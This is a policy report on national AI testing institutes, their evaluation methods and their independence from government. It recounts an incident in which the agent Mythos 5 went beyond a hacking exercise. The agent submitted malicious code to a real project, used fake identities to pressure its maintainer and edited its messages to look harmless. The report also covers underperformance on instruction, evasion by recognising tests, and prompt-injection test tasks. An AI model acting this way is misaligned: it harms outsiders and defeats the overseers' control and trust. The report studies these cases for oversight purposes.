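AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's protections against biological misuse as they did for a model released six months earlier. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI also found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, and the law firm CMS used this finding as the headline of *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

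In the spring of 2026 AISI reported that the doubling time for hacking tasks had shortened and that the newest models, including Mythos Preview, were ahead of its earlier trends. AISI gave Mythos Preview expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, with about five runs and up to 50 million tokens for each. It succeeded 73% of the time.

On The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished the range in three of them and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial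 equipment.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The ranges had no human defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended target. This conclusion is more useful to a government than a general statement that a model is good at hacking, because it suggests which organisations need help first.

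The conclusion held for about a month. In mid-May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts per test, the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could easily be partly luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that the latest models had saturated AISI's test environment. A range that the best models can finish is not much use for telling them apart, so AISI has had to plan harder ones with active defences.

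Testing models from several companies under the same conditions also helps governments check developers' claims about their own models. Anthropic presented Mythos as a huge advance in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on several cyber benchmarks and was released without a catastrophe. AISI's results give some support to both sides. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models, but within weeks GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of its cyber ranges from start to finish.

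Britain can also estimate how long it has before criminals can download models with such abilities. AISI compared leading closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A ministry planning its cyberdefences can treat the current gap as a rough deadline.

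### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

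In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It created false identities to press the volunteer who maintains the project into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

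Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic leaving its systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI acknowledged its own part in this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke out of the exercise in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

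The institute also wrote that it exists to find such behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", which overstates how controlled this one was. The agents never broke into AISI's other systems, but the institute had little control over what they did on the internet, and the worst attempt failed because a volunteer was cautious.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, and could resume most of the paused tests. It had also begun to audit past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

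### What the replays added

AISI's first account left open whether Mythos 5 had known that its targets were real. The institute returned to that question in October by replaying the incident on a simulated internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). A model on a long task regularly writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added statements showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue.

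Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with 16 such statements in the summary. When the researchers asked it about the attack separately, about four statements were enough that most of its answers stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument the researchers identified favoured continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks. They could not confirm this because they had no detailed information about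 how Anthropic trained the model.

The team then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models behave the same way. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Simulated runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
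| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models look much safer here, but they were also far more likely to raise the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked on the assumption that nothing was real. Opus 4.8 ran out of room to work in most of its runs, so its figure may be too low.

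Nobody could have done this study from published papers. The researchers needed the original transcripts, models with their filters off and the full text of each model's reasoning, which developers do not normally show customers. They also needed permission to publish results that embarrassed two of the companies that supply AISI with models.

The institute deserves credit for disclosing the incident a week after discovering it, naming the models and publishing its own mistakes. It also agreed to give the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

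METR's review matters because the October study is less independent than it may look. The study covers only the models' failings, and the institute's are in the August report. The researchers discussed their findings with Anthropic, which published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. They also used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify what the models did, even though it was one of the models under test. None of this makes the results wrong, and the highest rate in the table belongs to an Anthropic model.

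### Where the institute's knowledge runs out

AISI sees what companies agree to show it. Unlike the EU, Britain has not given officials a legal power to evaluate models, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A company that dislikes a result could submit its next model late, give AISI less access to it or withhold it altogether. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them. For instance, AISI and its American counterpart did not need the developer's cooperation to test the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and they found it weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models.

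The public and other governments see less than AISI does. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, although the institute had tested the safeguards of 22 models whose names it withheld. Those tests involved 1.8 million attempts to make models misbehave, and every model did so at least once. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of how testers got past a safeguard would help criminals do the same. Leaving out the names is harder to defend, because a hospital or ministry choosing between products can't use an anonymous result. AISI has improved on this in 2026 by publishing results for named models, but it still chooses which results to release.

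Tests of what a model can do are also more reliable than tests of what it will choose to do, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw into a sealed environment on its research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together some of the staff's recent research. In its work on whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI has also acknowledged that its current methods might miss a sophisticated model that acted only when it was confident of success.

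The institute covers a narrower range of subjects than an expert panel. Its tests can show whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but they provide little information about machine translation in Tigrinya or the long-term effect of AI on employment. Even on hacking, a minister needs a synthesis that connects test results with evidence about what criminals do.

### How other countries have organised the work

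Few governments could copy the British institute. They would have to compete with AI companies for staff, pay for very long test runs and, after July 2026, monitor agents closely enough to keep them away from strangers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the Network, the international group of such institutes. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada belong to it, but India and China do not.

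Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and involved many ministries in its work. The institute has focused largely on guides that help companies test their own systems. In May 2024, Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute, so it had academic staff from the start.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, which AISI lacks. Canada started its institute also in November 2024. Its budget of C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's. Independent academics do part of the Canadian institute's work with grants they receive through the research organisation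 CIFAR, and the National Research Council carries out projects for the government.

India announced a "hub and spoke" institute in January 2025, whose small centre distributes projects to universities and other partners. Its priorities include Indian languages and social conditions, which British tests hardly cover. China has no single equivalent of AISI. In February 2025 a group of universities, state research institutes and other organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions while its members carry out their own research and testing.

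Most governments have no comparable institute and must rely on what the testing countries publish, so they too miss any result that the UK government withholds.

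## Can a national institute stay independent of its government?

The United States has shown how quickly a government can cut back the test results that other countries rely on. The American testing centre has had three names since the Biden administration created it. In 2026 it lost two directors, and the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on AI models. The measurements it has published look sound, but political influence mainly affects which models it tests publicly and which results it may release.

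### From safety institute to CAISSI

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that handles measurement and technical standards. Before the government changed, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models, both before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

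President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The institute survived, but that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports. It stayed within NIST and kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* adds the tasks of comparing American systems with those of adversaries, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

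Those tasks conflict. Staff who measure the gap between American and Chinese models must be free to report that it is closing, but an office that promotes American dominance has a reason to downplay that.

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. The remit on NIST's CAISSI page is almost identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

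### Public tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes results from 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). On software and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

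Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The test results supported the first claim at the time. The second is a policy opinion, and it appeared in the same press release as the results.

The centre's staff tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and explained their method more fully in their 1 May report. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and borrowed a technique from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50%. The staff then found the values that best fitted all the results, which let them place models on one scale even when the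 models had taken different tests.

On that scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. The staff concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. A selection of the results shows where the difference came from.

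| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
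| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

Most of the gap comes from the hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning tests, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. The centre built the first two itself, and PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are fair. But a developer cannot easily train a model for a private test, and the staff had fixed their set of benchmarks before they saw the results. The science and mathematics tests were too easy to show much difference between these models.

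The staff also published a finding that did not suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 they had reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best model. In 2026 they found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

The choice of targets is easier to criticise as political. The president's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, between the two DeepSeek evaluations, and its later public reports also concerned Chinese models. The DeepSeek reports used American models for comparison, and the 2025 summary gave a single jailbreaking figure for all of them. The centre also has a practical reason to test open-weight Chinese models, since it can do so without the developer's cooperation. But the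 White House had told it to evaluate Chinese models, so the staff did not choose their public targets on technical grounds alone.

### The order to stop publishing

The centre gained access to more models in the spring of 2026, but it also lost two directors that year. In April the administration removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Between the two departures, the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

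In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models for the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

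Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

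Some assessments still came out during the pause. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released that model. The GLM-5.2 report also includes hacking scores for American models with some of their safeguards turned off. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the possible milestones and GLM-5.2 achieved 21%. If officials wanted to keep all such results private, they did not do so consistently.

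The reports were not simply propaganda either, since the staff wrote that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks they tried had succeeded against it. In 2025 the centre had found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The GLM-5.2 report, however, has no section on propaganda or censorship, even though the president's own Action Plan had asked for that research. Khanna demanded an explanation from Lutnick in August.

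Selective publication can mislead governments even if every published figure is correct. A foreign ministry that reads the July reports will learn that GLM-5.2 helped with every task in a test on writing software attacks. If an American model fails a test of its safeguards and officials withhold the result, the ministry will overestimate the difference between the two models.

### What Executive Order 14409 changed

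On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the main role in testing models for hacking ability to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. They had 60 days to design classified benchmarks and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order requires them to consult NIST but does not mention the centre.

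A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer gives federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to let organisations such as power companies and banks find and fix weaknesses. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

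The director of the NSA makes the final decision on which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The same agency therefore helps to write the test, sets the pass mark and applies it. The order provides for agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives the public no right to see them.

*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points to gaps in this arrangement. The order does not settle what happens if the agencies need more than 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree about a danger. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would slow innovation. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. Political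 pressure of this kind limits the evidence before testing begins, because testers with less time can try fewer things.

The voluntary label may also understate the pressure on companies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It apparently did so after another company warned about a loophole in the models' safeguards. The agencies had not yet built their classified tests. Developers that saw this happen have reason to stay on good terms with the government, but also to worry about what officials will do with any weakness they find.

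### A framework outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and invited companies to the White House to discuss it. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported.

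By then the NSA was taking a leading part in the programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on its plans, but the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the industry the tests covered.

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents.

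ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said that the testing centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The centre still had no permanent director, so the head of NIST was doing both jobs, and the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

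Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please technology companies. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding, so it shows only an opportunity to interfere. Even so, an informal reporting line is a poor arrangement for a body that assesses products, because Congress may have no record of who asked the staff to change what.

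### The case for secrecy

Officials have said little publicly to defend these arrangements, but there are strong arguments for keeping much of the work secret. Criminals can learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking ability which model to get and what to use it for. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after such a report appears. A report on a closed model still gives thieves a reason to steal the model, and shows a rival government where American companies are ahead.

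Classified tests can also be better than public ones, because the NSA can draw on knowledge of foreign hackers' methods and of software flaws that the public does not know about. Publishing the tasks would give that knowledge away. Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to score just below it.

Companies also need confidentiality, because a developer that lends the government an unreleased model exposes valuable trade secrets and may refuse to do so if the results could become public. Budd, who wants the centre to publish more, accepts that the NSA's expertise is critical and that theft by foreign adversaries is a real danger. Britain's institute also keeps test tasks private and has withheld the names of models whose safeguards it broke.

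These arguments justify withholding test tasks, working attacks and some results, at least until software makers have fixed the flaws. They are much less convincing as reasons to withhold the framework's basic rules. A hacker gains little from knowing what happens when a company disputes a finding or how a bank qualifies as a trusted partner. The centre's staff published PortBench scores in its own reports without releasing the tasks, so partial disclosure is possible.

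Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmarks should stay classified. Its main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

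Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess AI models. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. Several already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services after an outside assessment.

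This would make technical errors less likely and give the NSA's director a second opinion to answer. It would do less to protect the findings from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. A research centre that relies on the department for most of its income will find it hard to insist on an unwelcome conclusion, especially if the public never learns what it advised. Another step would also take time out of a review that lasts 30 days at most, so the assessors would probably have to work alongside the agencies rather than after them. Liu considers the extra cost manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist.

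Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs and written in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This half of the proposal is easier to carry out, and the criteria would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and the Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Published criteria would make it easier to spot a partner that was chosen for its connections.

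### Law, leadership and the right to publish

No statute establishes the American centre, so a commerce secretary could change its name and purpose with an announcement, and the president could give part of its work to other agencies with an executive order. Members of Congress wrote letters objecting to these changes.

In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously backed H.R. 9363, a bill to put the centre into law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill provides $20 million a year, twice the centre's budget in each of the previous three years. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, believes the work needs about $100 million. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a hearing that the centre could use more resources, since it has to recruit people who could earn far more in industry.

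Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish or bypass, but it would not make the staff independent. The NSA's position in government is much more secure, yet the Brennan Center describes a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025. The rules for hiring and dismissing a director matter at least as much as legal status. A director whose predecessor lost the job in four days will think carefully before signing a report that embarrasses the White House. A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would reduce that pressure. An acting director who also runs the parent agency has neither the time nor the job security to resist it.

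The right to publish is the most important of these protections, and the centre has never clearly had it. The UN Panel can release its findings without asking any government. A national institute that handles classified material cannot have quite the same freedom, but the law could require its director to publish a summary of every completed evaluation after a fixed delay, whether the model is American or Chinese. Officials who wanted to withhold something would have to explain why to a congressional committee. They could still protect a dangerous detail but would find it much harder to publish only the results that suited them.

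## Can national institutes check one another's results?

If officials in one country hold back or soften a test result, an institute in another country could expose this by testing the same model. Ten governments' institutes could do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members have published three joint tests, which show how easily competent teams get different scores from the same model. So far, members have put more effort into agreeing on how to test than into checking one another's published findings.

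### A forum without binding duties

The Network grew out of a statement that governments released at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed the statement and might have joined the Network, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that the US government confirmed Kenya as the final member that September. The Network first met in San Francisco in November, with the United States as chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

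The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the group as a "forum" and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. It qualifies each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members may share the results of their national tests, but they have no duty to do so or to let another member repeat a test.

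China was not a founder and is still not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the association that Chinese organisations formed in February 2025 as an attempt to be included. Because China has no say in the methods, it has an easy reason to reject members' test results for Chinese models.

The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change is meant to help measurement keep pace with the technology. The British and American institutes had dropped the word from their own names earlier that year. In 2024 the members had promised to help governments understand the risks of AI and to suggest solutions, but the new name mentions only measurement and science.

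That narrower purpose is probably easier for the current American government to support. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Because one member has that aim, the network is unlikely to invite China soon.

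### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that they chose well-known, fairly easy tests because they wanted to compare their methods. One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, tests reading and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The F1 score for SQuAD2.0 is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it includes).

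| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompt used for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For the mathematics test, all three teams first showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight problems, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from the text differently. The correction changed Singapore's estimate of the model's failure rate from one problem in ten to about one in 26.

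The British and American reading scores differed by nine points because the American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model, not because either team had made a mistake. The American score is therefore a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get. If each institute had tested a different model this way, a government could easily have concluded that one model was much better than the other.

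The American team also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help with such tests.

### Graders and translators

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which Singapore AISI described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and lists every member except the United States as a participant. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, intellectual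 property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks.

Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, and other members graded the answers in languages their staff knew. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether the computing environment affected the results. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks.

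A third AI model graded the same answers. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. The tested models often began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, and the AI grader tended to accept those answers. In Japanese, the disagreement between graders was larger than the 11-point gap between the two models' average scores, so changing the grader could hide a real difference between models or create a false one.

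Translation caused less obvious problems. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers and found that one prompt, meant to elicit a copyright violation, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired in 2016, so a helpful answer was legal there, and the prompt would not have been a fair test in Canada however well it was translated.

### How small choices change an agent's score

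The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. The same nine members took part, again without the United States, although the testers used American code for one set of hacking tasks. Singapore led one strand, with tests in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

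In one kind of fraud task, the agent had to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Across all the fraud and leak tasks, one agent passed 46% of the time on average and the other 23%. These rates understate how safely the agents behaved, because the graders also failed an agent that refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not operate its tools.

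The exercise provides evidence on four choices that can affect a score:

- **The grader.** Two AI judges assessed the agents' work on the fraud and leak tasks. They disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient.
- **Translation.** The teams had to translate parts of the agents' software tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail even though it had understood the request.
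- **Sampling settings.** A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the average score of one anonymous model, Model E, fell by about 39% on a set of hacking tasks called Intercode. Model F was much less sensitive, perhaps because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words.
- **Prompt wording.** Extra instructions to reason step by step lowered Model E's success rate on Intercode from 67.5% to 62%. But a statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompts, so the drop may be chance.

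The choice of test mattered more than any of these settings. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, a harder set. Both tests consist of capture-the-flag hacking exercises, so a press release could describe either figure as the model's "hacking score".

Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would probably have worked around these problems.

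A setting that makes little difference for one model may matter a great deal for another. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped these two models, whereas Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's tests. The published summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, mistakenly reverses one of the full report's findings by stating that higher temperatures hurt Model F and left Model E largely unaffected.

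### What a second test can catch

A ministry that cannot run its own tests receives a score and perhaps a short description of the method. Its officials cannot tell whether the software misread the answers or an AI judge graded them too leniently. If a second team gets a similar score with its own code and graders, such mistakes are much less likely. If the scores differ, the teams need to share code and transcripts, as they did in 2024, because nobody can tell from the scores alone which team made the mistake.

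Repeating a test won't expose a fault in the materials if both teams use the same ones. Any institute that used the Intercode task with the misnamed file could have underestimated the models it tested in the same way. A useful check would include a different test of the same ability.

The first exercise remains the Network's clearest example of replication, because three teams tested one model and published their scores side by side. In later exercises, members mostly divided the work among themselves. They also anonymised the results, so a government could learn about testing methods but could not find out which model had the weaker safeguards.

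Members agreed in February 2026 that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The results governments care about most are the hardest to repeat. To repeat AISI's tests of Mythos, for example, another institute would need access to the unreleased model and AISI's private hacking ranges. Results for open-weight models are easier to repeat.

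### The guidance of July 2026

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the Network's first best practice document, came out in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies or governments. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, and it draws heavily on guidance from NIST.

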